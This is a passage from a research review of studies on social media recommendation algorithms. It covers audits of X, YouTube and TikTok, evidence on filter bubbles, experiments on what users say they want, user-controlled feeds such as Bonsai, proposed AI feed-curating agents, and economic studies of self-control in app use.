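Later audits sometimes use "amplification" in another sense. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a sock-puppet study of X during the 2024 US election, compared the algorithmic feeds of partisan accounts with those of politically balanced accounts. This comparison can show how X treats different users, but not how the algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one. If X had pushed one politician's posts equally to everyone, the measure would have shown no amplification.

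### Separating taste from recommendation on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have long claimed that its recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" toward extreme videos. Researchers have tested this in two ways and reached different conclusions. Some used sock puppets, automated accounts that clicked on whatever YouTube suggested. These accounts ended up with politically biased recommendations, which suggested that the algorithm was responsible. Other researchers studied real people's viewing and found that they didn't watch more radical videos over time. The people who did watch radical videos also visited similar sites elsewhere, so their own interests seemed a likelier cause. Neither method shows what the same person would have watched if she had followed the recommendations more or less closely.

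Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to make that comparison. They took viewing histories from a representative panel of American desktop users and gave each selected history to four bots. All four watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.

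The team scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, which suggests that the algorithm was not pushing her toward partisanship. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for people who watched centrist news. On the team's scale, a typical video scores 0 and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. For a history of 30 far-right and 30 centrist videos, the estimated gap is roughly 0.09 for the bot that played the top suggestion.

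The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's interests change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar suggestions looked like those of someone who had always watched centrist videos. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

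This is good evidence that passively following YouTube's suggestions didn't lead people to extremes in early 2023, but weaker evidence about how people would behave without a recommender. The real viewer had also been choosing from YouTube's suggestions, so the bot that copied her reflected both her taste and the algorithm's influence, and earlier recommendations may have helped form that taste. The heaviest group contained only 17 histories, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce "borderline" content, so their findings don't show that the earlier warnings were wrong.

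*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys with the browsing records of 1,181 Americans in 2020 to study how people reach these channels. A small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels. These viewers often subscribed or arrived through links on other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels.

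The algorithm still has a role in this account, because subscribing to a channel prompts YouTube to recommend its videos. It seems to do more to keep committed viewers watching than to recruit new ones. That is less alarming than a rabbit hole, but reliably recommending new extremist videos to resentful viewers who already follow the channels may still do harm.

### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

A YouTube viewer can pick from a page of thumbnails, but TikTok plays the next video, so its algorithm has more control over what people see. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran sock puppet accounts on phones with their locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels on one political side, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers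 collected more than 280,000 recommendations from 323 successful runs over 27 weeks.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 percent of the time.

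The researchers built 48 statistical models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the imbalance, and in every model it was larger than these measures predicted. This doesn't settle the cause, because the Republican training channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, and TikTok may treat the two kinds of channel differently. The team also classified videos from their transcripts, but only 23 percent of the recommended videos had transcripts, according to an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). That version reports no significant partisan difference between videos with and without transcripts.

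Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, compared politics with other subjects. Their 68 accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos in September 2025 and January 2026. In one part of the study, each account searched for and watched 25 videos on a single contested topic, all from one side of the debate, then spent up to an hour a day on the feed for 15 days. The account watched in full, liked and bookmarked every video that a language model classified as matching its interests. It did the same with cooking videos, as a neutral comparison.

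| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics soon filled 60 to 80 percent of the feed and stayed there. Cooking videos displaced the other topics. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos were shown about two vaccine videos on average, for or against, over the 15 days. Hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly common, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. TikTok may deliberately hold back topics that attract misinformation. But the accounts also liked every cooking video they were shown, which gave the algorithm an easy alternative. A real person who cared only about vaccines might have had a different feed.

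Four more accounts watched and liked political videos from both sides equally, and TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones. This seems to contradict the Republican tilt of 2024. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain it. Another possibility is that attacks on the president's party do well, which would have favored Republicans in 2024 and Democrats by 2026. But Huszár and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either governments or oppositions on Twitter, and four accounts over nine days are very little evidence.

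YouTube's recommendations of short videos seem to lead away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election. Political content fell sharply after the starting video, and in the Taiwan chains most of what followed was entertainment. There is much less evidence about Instagram. Mosnar and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had audited its recommendations, although Meta's 2020 experiment included Instagram's feed.

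### How the filter-bubble claim fares

In a 2011 book, the activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalization surrounds people with things they already like and agree with. If this happens, a feed should match its user's views more closely over time, opposing views should become rare, and both effects should be stronger than on a feed without personalization.

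The audits partly support the first prediction. Pecher's accounts with a political leaning mostly got videos from their own side and only occasionally from the other. But the balance between the sides didn't shift over the 15 days, so TikTok learned each account's leaning early and didn't keep narrowing the feed. On Facebook in 2020, the algorithmic feed contained somewhat more from like-minded sources than the chronological one, but also slightly more from the other side.

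X provides the clearest evidence against the claim, since Epstein's study found that its For You feed amplified posts that clashed with users' values. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, according to Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the company adjusted the algorithm after the results came out and cut such content by a factor of ten (IT之家, *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率*, 2026), but no audit has yet confirmed this.

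Feeds seem to personalize topics strongly. In Pecher's audit, about 70 percent of videos soon matched the interests of accounts trained on both cooking and a contested topic. Users can usually change the topics they see by watching other things, as the YouTube bots did. Users who never try will keep seeing the same topics.

Seeing more posts from the other side isn't always an improvement. If a feed selects opposing posts because they make a user angry, she will mostly see her opponents at their most irritating, and she might end up with a less accurate view of them than someone who rarely encounters them.

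### What rankings teach creators

Audits and feed experiments mostly take the supply of posts as given. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking gradually changes this supply for everyone, because people who post learn which messages it helps spread. Clementson thinks this explains how experiments can find little short-term persuasion while feeds still do serious damage. In Meta's experiment, for example, people with the chronological feed were still reading posts by authors who had spent years learning what Facebook's algorithm promoted.

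There is strong evidence that hostile or emotional posts are rewarded with more engagement. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports an analysis of millions of posts in which members of Congress got far more engagement when they attacked the other party than when they described their achievements. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, found that toxic and partisan content also got more engagement in a study of 51,680 political videos. William Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that each additional word expressing both emotion and moral judgment was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. But these studies measure how audiences respond, and angry posts might get more replies on a chronological feed too. The algorithm increases the reward by showing popular posts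 to more people.

There is also some evidence that people learn to express more outrage when others reward it with likes and shares. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterward. The researchers then controlled the feedback in two experiments with 240 people in total, and rewarding outrage produced more of it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues on his blog that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect social media has.

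The supply could also change without anyone learning anything, because creators who get little attention may quit. Suppose 50 creators make angry videos and 50 make calm ones. If 5 of the angry creators and 20 of the calm ones quit, the angry share rises from 50 to 60 percent, although no individual has become angrier.

Evidence that ranking has changed the total supply is much weaker. Politics in the United States might have become angrier for other reasons, such as cable television and talk radio, which also reward attacks. To isolate the algorithm's effect, a platform could stop giving extra reach to angry posts by a randomly chosen group of authors, then compare what they write over the next year with other authors' posts. This would capture only part of the effect, because the chosen authors would still copy successful posts by everyone else. Clementson's argument is plausible and its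 first two steps have support, but nobody has measured how far the whole process has gone.

### Bots, donors and effects on people

Sock-puppet audits depend on many small decisions about how a fake user should behave. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers first had accounts passively watch many partisan videos and found that this wasn't enough to make TikTok's recommendations political. Ibrahim's accounts were also trained by watching videos, yet their feeds clearly differed by party.

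Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits more than three years later and got different results. In one of the original studies, following an account had affected recommendations most, but in the new one watch time did. They also found that using a different measure of personalization could completely change the conclusion. The records they requested from TikTok on their bots suggested that the recommender sometimes didn't take the bots' likes into account. The "follow" button on the website didn't seem to work even for people. An audit can therefore report that a signal has little influence when the platform never registered it.

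Even a well-designed bot imitates only a new user. Most of these accounts are a few days or weeks old, while someone who has used TikTok for five years has given it far more data. Donated data can cover those years, but most people don't want to share it. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 TikTok users to donate their histories. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never followed through, probably because of privacy concerns. If people with embarrassing or extreme histories are the most reluctant to donate, donated data will make feeds look tamer than they are.

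Even a complete record of someone's feed would not show how it affected them. *STUDY* (AdNews, 2026) describes a field experiment that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Their beliefs about false claims, trust in mainstream media and political polarization didn't measurably change, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) similarly found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. That research used two large American panels that combined surveys with online tracking.

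Exposure to hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party, as it did within a week in Piccardi's experiment. An audit found that Democratic accounts on TikTok saw more than twice as many attacks on their own side as Republican accounts did. That is a real difference in what the app shows, but only an experiment on people could test whether the attacks changed anyone's vote.

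## Surveys of what users want and trials of feeds they can steer

Audits can show that a user's feed contains many political attacks, but not whether she wants to see them, and her clicks are weak evidence of what she wants. Some researchers have therefore asked users what they want to see, and others have let them write instructions for their own feeds.

### Rating tweets from both feeds

People's behavior suggests that they prefer algorithmic feeds. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day than other users, according to a 2022 analysis cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would also say they prefer algorithmic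 feeds when asked.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey service. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and covered the page so that nobody saw the tweets before the survey questions. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, which made it hard to tell which feed a tweet had come from. For each tweet, one question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent.

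Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The researchers scored answers as 1, 0 or −1. If the ratings had an SD of 0.8, the overall gain would be equivalent to moving about 5 in every 100 answers up one step, and the political loss to moving about 14 in every 100 down one step.

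The small overall gain doesn't prove that people use the algorithmic feed against their wishes. A chronological feed runs out of new tweets, while an algorithmic one can keep adding posts from strangers, so people might see more tweets on it even if they liked each one equally. The result for political tweets is harder to explain this way, because the algorithm picked tweets that participants said they wanted less.

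Participants also rated the anger expressed in the algorithm's political tweets 0.75 SD higher than in the chronological ones. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.24 SD more hostile to the other party and said these tweets made them feel worse about that party by 0.17 SD. Piccardi's experiment left open whether the platform's own ranking promotes hostile posts, and these results are good evidence that it did in early 2023. But participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. Later that year, people who spent about seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed in Gauthier's experiment showed no change in affective polarization, so the feelings may not last.

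### What happens when stated preferences decide

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. If someone said yes to seven of her twenty tweets, was indifferent to eight and said no to five, her third feed would contain the seven plus three picked at random from the eight.

These feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own party were rarer, while attacks on the other party were about as common. People who choose deliberately may therefore build a more one-sided feed than the algorithm would.

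The same may not be true of other kinds of groups. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Some people may regret favoring their own race when they stop to think about it, but see nothing wrong with favoring their own party.

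The researchers reduced the political drawback with a small change: when tweets tied, they chose the ones least hostile toward the other party instead of picking at random. In the example, the three extra tweets would be the least hostile of the eight, and the reader would be no worse off by her own ratings, since she was indifferent to all eight. The change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

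The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them. Participants may have rejected the other side's tweets because the tweets were rude, and a platform with millions of posts could find politer ones. The sample was also young, with 53 percent aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

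### Polls, defaults and what people mean

In a 2026 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds*). Among the heaviest social media users, 38 percent preferred chronological feeds and 44 percent preferred algorithmic ones.

Heavy users may have grown to like the algorithm, as Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests in its report on the poll. But people who already like algorithmic feeds also have more reason to spend time on them. Age could also explain part of the pattern, since Sky TG24 reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, and young people tend to use social media more. One poll can't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

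Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier YouGov poll, which asked about each kind of feed separately, 76 percent of Americans called chronological order a good idea and 48 percent said the same of algorithmic order. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24 percent approved of both. Some of the 46 percent who chose chronological feeds in 2026 may therefore not strongly object to algorithmic ones.

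Few people act on this preference. Research at Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. But people tend to leave settings alone, so their settings are a poor guide to whether they want a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72 percent did. When Meta turned it on for them, 35 percent left it on. The default affected both figures, so neither measures how many users wanted the option.

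Survey answers can mislead in other ways. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Many also choose 4 or 5 on any five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that a merely decent video doesn't get the top score.

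People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. Someone may ask for more news because she wants to be better informed, and then find it depressing. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people whose feeds included extra news reported slightly worse experiences.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between chronological and algorithmic feeds a false one, because platforms could build many better algorithms than the ones they use by default. Some of these alternatives use survey answers to rank content.

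### How survey answers enter a ranking

Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms use surveys to rank posts, drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and on public and leaked documents. The platform shows a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" with a small random sample of posts. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how each user would answer for each candidate post. The ranking formula then adds this prediction, with its own weight, to others such as the predicted chance of a like. Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys.

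Surveys can reach people who never press "like" and ask about things that a click leaves ambiguous. But predictions of survey answers are weak; one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose half of all posts would be worth a user's time. If predictions and answers follow the usual bell curves, picking posts from the top half of predictions raises that proportion only to 56 percent. A feed is more selective, picking a few dozen posts from thousands of candidates, and about 71 percent of posts in the top 1 percent of predictions would be worth the user's time. The real gain would be smaller, because the survey prediction is only one of many terms in the score used to rank posts.

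In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with people continuing to use the service, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

There is better evidence on quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some quality scores, including one for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two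 years they were less active than everyone else.

Both cases fit Kleinberg's two-selves model, in which tempting content raises engagement until the user stays away. They also suggest that companies can make this mistake without noticing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change based on experiments that run for one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favored the trashier feed on both platforms.

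Companies also choose the questions. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A feed based on surveys therefore still partly reflects what the company wanted to hear, even if the answers are true.

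Even large ranking changes rarely make people noticeably happier with a platform. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people who reported the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

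### Buttons that few people press

Controls such as "not interested" let a user object to a particular post without waiting for a survey. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control besides following accounts. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Prompts and more visible buttons can raise participation, and one platform increased it as much as tenfold.

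These rare presses can still improve everyone's feed. When Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of posts to predict what other people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. But groups of users may abuse these signals by reporting or blocking an opponent's posts to make them less visible to others, so some platforms limit how much the signals count.

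It is unclear how well buttons such as "not interested" work for the people who press them. For *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues interviewed 15 Bluesky users about their experiences on social media. One said that asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference, and another said the same of Bluesky. A third said that pressing "not interested" on Twitter was enough to stop seeing things. That person had also muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics but still saw political posts, presumably because a post can be political without containing any of those words.

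Users can't easily judge a button's effect, because they don't know what the feed would have contained if they hadn't pressed it. Researchers could measure the effect by giving several automated accounts the same history, as the YouTube audit did, and pressing the button on only some of them.

Platforms have recently started to accept instructions in ordinary language. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Instagram has a similar feature, also called "Your Algorithm", for choosing topics in its main feed, short videos and Explore page. Meta published a guide to these controls in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). On Threads, another Meta app, people can give the algorithm instructions in a public post.

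Users can now write "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which would be hard to express with buttons. But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so past behavior still affects what people see. The company also has a commercial reason to keep recommending things users didn't ask for. In describing the Threads feature, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* acknowledges that better prediction has reduced people's sense of agency, but adds that the major apps would be "significantly less important" without recommendations. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its feed stays much the same.

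### When an instruction and a click conflict

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when a user's later behavior contradicts her instruction. He gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything she can find about a serious illness because her friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the user's feed keeps showing videos about the illness.

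If she tells the app to stop showing her the videos and the software treats her instruction as one more signal, the effect may wear off without her knowledge. For example, the videos might have a score of 0.30 and need 0.15 to appear. If her instruction subtracts 0.20, the score falls to 0.10 and the videos disappear. If each related article she reads then adds 0.02, the videos will return after three articles, even if she read those only because a colleague sent them to her.

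Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. He would let the software keep adjusting softer requests, such as "show less", as long as their meaning is clear. The app should also make clear what a request covers. Someone who pauses disaster videos may still want to search for newspaper coverage of disasters and keep the accounts she follows. TikTok, by contrast, tells users that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

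His rule is especially important for second-order preferences. A user who asks for less gossip because she can't resist it will probably click on some when a friend sends it. If those clicks cancel her instruction, the control fails in the situation she wanted it for.

A firm rule also has drawbacks. If she later develops the illness herself, she may miss a useful video about treatment because she has forgotten that she excluded the subject. If her recent reading suggests that she wants the topic back, the software could ask her before restoring it.

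European law requires some choice but doesn't settle this conflict. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. A chronological feed would satisfy this requirement, and a list of the most popular posts probably would too.

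Platforms don't have to make the version without profiling the default. Few people opted out of Twitter's algorithmic feed or turned on Meta's hidden like counts, so most Europeans will probably never select this version. Because people rarely change defaults, low use would be weak evidence that they don't want it. The option is also all or nothing, so the woman with the healthy friend would have to give up every personalized recommendation to get rid of one topic.

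Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but then starts learning from their behavior again. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it judges whether platforms have met their legal duties to children.

### Feeds built from written aims

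Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built at Princeton, starts from the user's instructions and ignores her clicks. It creates feeds on Bluesky in four steps:

1. The user describes the feed she wants. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and searches to draw on, and lists of what to include and limit. She can edit all of these.
2. The software collects recent posts from those sources, up to 100 from each, and looks for new ones every half hour.
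3. A language model reads each post and scores it from 0 to 10 against her lists. Posts of a kind she never wants to see get 0, and the software removes them.
4. The software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and she chooses how much each one matters.

In the last step, it ranks the posts separately on each of the three measures and combines the ranks. In this example, which has three posts and invented weights, first place on a measure earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

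| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total if relevance gets 70% and the others 15% each | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long thread on quantum computing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| New physics article | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Popular joke about physicists | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The thread comes first if she cares mostly about relevance and last if she weights everything equally. On most platforms the company sets these weights, but Bonsai lets the user set them.

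El Malki and colleagues interviewed 15 people, who used the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered several subjects, and the other 16 covered a single interest, such as college basketball or video game development. Fifteen of the 36 feeds included instructions to remove or reduce something. One participant in Britain wanted the usual chronological feed "without any US mention".

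Participants valued being able to choose which topics they saw from a single account. Several followed researchers who also posted about politics or football. Following someone brings in everything they write, but with Bonsai a participant could see a colleague's posts about research and skip those about politics.

Some participants also felt freer in how they used likes and follows. On an ordinary platform, a person who likes a friend's post about a new job may worry about getting job posts for a week. Bonsai did not learn from likes, so participants could like a post just to be friendly. They also felt less pressure to follow colleagues out of politeness, since following no longer determined what they saw.

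The system followed instructions fairly well. Seven people checked a sample of posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70 percent relevant, 16 percent irrelevant, and another 7 percent to be posts of a kind the user had asked not to see.

Effort was a bigger obstacle. Four participants worked on their feeds and thought the improvement was worth the effort. Five were satisfied with their first attempt and made few changes. The other six were disappointed and either gave up on that feed or built a different one. One of these six tried to recreate his usual feed, noticed that he mostly engaged with people he already followed, and went back to the original. Even a participant who liked the results complained that the system couldn't learn from behavior: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

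Some wishes were hard to write down. One participant couldn't describe her sense of humor well enough for the software to find matching posts. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this when other people had to live through it. A third disliked writing rules that would create an echo chamber, though they admitted that clicking had the same result. People may judge themselves for what they write, so a written instruction isn't always a more honest guide to what they want than a survey answer.

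The study provides good evidence that people can build feeds this way and that some enjoy it, but very little evidence of how many would. Fourteen of the 15 participants were academics, all were already on Bluesky, and they got $50 for taking part. The study also had no comparison group, so some of their enthusiasm may have come from trying something new. Bluesky's own recommendations are less developed than those of larger platforms, which would make almost any alternative look better.

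The participant who wanted to be both lazy and in control suggested a compromise in which the user sets the aims and the software learns the details from her behavior. Facebook's new controls already combine what users say they want with data on their behavior. It is again hard to decide what to do when the two conflict, and users can check how a company handles this only if it explains how its software decides.

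### Agents that ask what matters

The assistants Schuster and Lazar prefer would do more of this work for the user. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls them Attention Guardians. They would be agents, language models that carry out a series of actions without supervision at each step. They would talk to the user about her interests and values, read the posts available to her, and decide which to show.

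*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to decide what a user would want to read. The researchers gave a model the transcript of a conversation about what she liked to read, followed by an article, and asked for the probability that she would be interested. An agent could do the same with a thousand posts, show her the top 50, and ask her about the difficult cases.

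An agent built on a language model would address several weaknesses of current recommenders. A conventional recommender has little information about a new post until people respond to it, while a language model can assess the post's content. Lazar and colleagues point out that language models can also classify posts by complex criteria and explain their conclusions about a user, which traditional recommenders struggle to do. If the agent infers that a user dislikes politics because she once complained about an election, she can correct it. The agent wouldn't need records of anyone's behavior, so a company without a large platform could provide one. Lazar therefore hopes that such agents could serve their users' interests instead of exploiting their attention.

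But an agent that ignores other people's behavior also lacks the information that makes recommenders good at discovery. The woman who would enjoy a video about restoring old accordions can't ask for it if she has never thought of it, and the agent wouldn't have data showing that people with similar histories liked it. Lazar thinks an agent could infer what would benefit her from its information about her, as a thoughtful friend might. It could probably infer that someone who repairs clocks would like accordion restoration, but some tastes have no such obvious connection to a person's other interests.

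Agents that browse on users' behalf also face practical obstacles. Lazar expects the major platforms to block them, so they may work only on open networks such as Bluesky. El Malki and colleagues think that having a large language model read every post for every user would be too slow and expensive for a large platform. They suggest using one to set the aims and cheaper models to do most of the ranking. Members of Cunningham's workshop doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. An agent that starts the conversation might get more answers, but it would also interrupt people more.

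The public may prefer simpler tools. In a YouGov survey about online content, 19 percent of Americans ranked blocking or muting people as the most useful tool, the largest share for any option. A third ranked AI summaries as the least useful. These results suggest that many people value a control with an obvious effect more than help from AI, although summarizing posts isn't the same as filtering them.

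Agents would also create a new kind of reliance. Schuster and Lazar's worries about lost practice and careless checking could apply even more to a good agent than to a feed. The user of an engagement-based feed has to keep deciding what to skip, but an agent would remove most of those items for her.

The conversations might give her some of this practice back. Few people have to say what they want from an hour online, and several Bonsai users found it interesting to try. But deciding once a month that friends matter more than celebrities is different from noticing on a given day that a friend sounds unhappy. The agent's questions could also influence the answers. Many people will say yes to "Would you like to be better informed about politics?", and the company that wrote the question will have helped decide what they read.

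As with a feed, the user wouldn't see what the agent had left out, but the agent could help her check by regularly showing her a random sample of hidden posts. If she would have wanted one in 20 of the hidden posts, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those about 64 percent of the time. She would still have to look at the samples, and she might stop after a few weeks without finding a mistake.

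## Studies of self-control, attention and judgment

A user who stops checking what her recommender hides may be busy, or she may have gotten worse at deciding what deserves her time. She needs self-control to close an app when she planned to, attention to keep her mind on a task, and judgment to decide how good something is. Someone can be strong in one and weak in another, so evidence that a feed strains self-control doesn't show whether it harms attention or judgment. Most studies measure the effects of whole apps, which makes it hard to separate the effects of ranking from those of features such as autoplay.

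### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (2021), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, measured both in about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

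To test for habits, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39 percent drop. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If money had been their only reason to cut back, the difference should have disappeared as soon as the payments stopped.

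To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them in place through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is good evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who could easily stop would have no reason to pay for a restriction.

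Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes they measured because their model assumes that habits amplify the problem. For example, if limits cut someone's use by 20 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and half of any reduction carried over to the next three, the reduction would grow to 30 minutes in the second period and 35 in the third, and would approach 40.

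The measured effect of the limits declined slightly instead of growing like this, perhaps because people lost some motivation. The 48-minute figure therefore depends on the model much more than the 22-minute figure does, although most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave higher estimates. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

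People vary widely around this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction: Evidence and policy implications* (2026), the same economists report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also stress that an overused app can still be valuable. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of the value a single platform provides to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

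Neither treatment changed what the apps showed people, so the experiment does not measure how much ranking contributes. The apps included Snapchat, where someone may struggle to stop messaging friends, and web browsers, which have no feed. The 31 percent estimate applies to this group of apps as they were in 2020, before short videos had spread to most of them.

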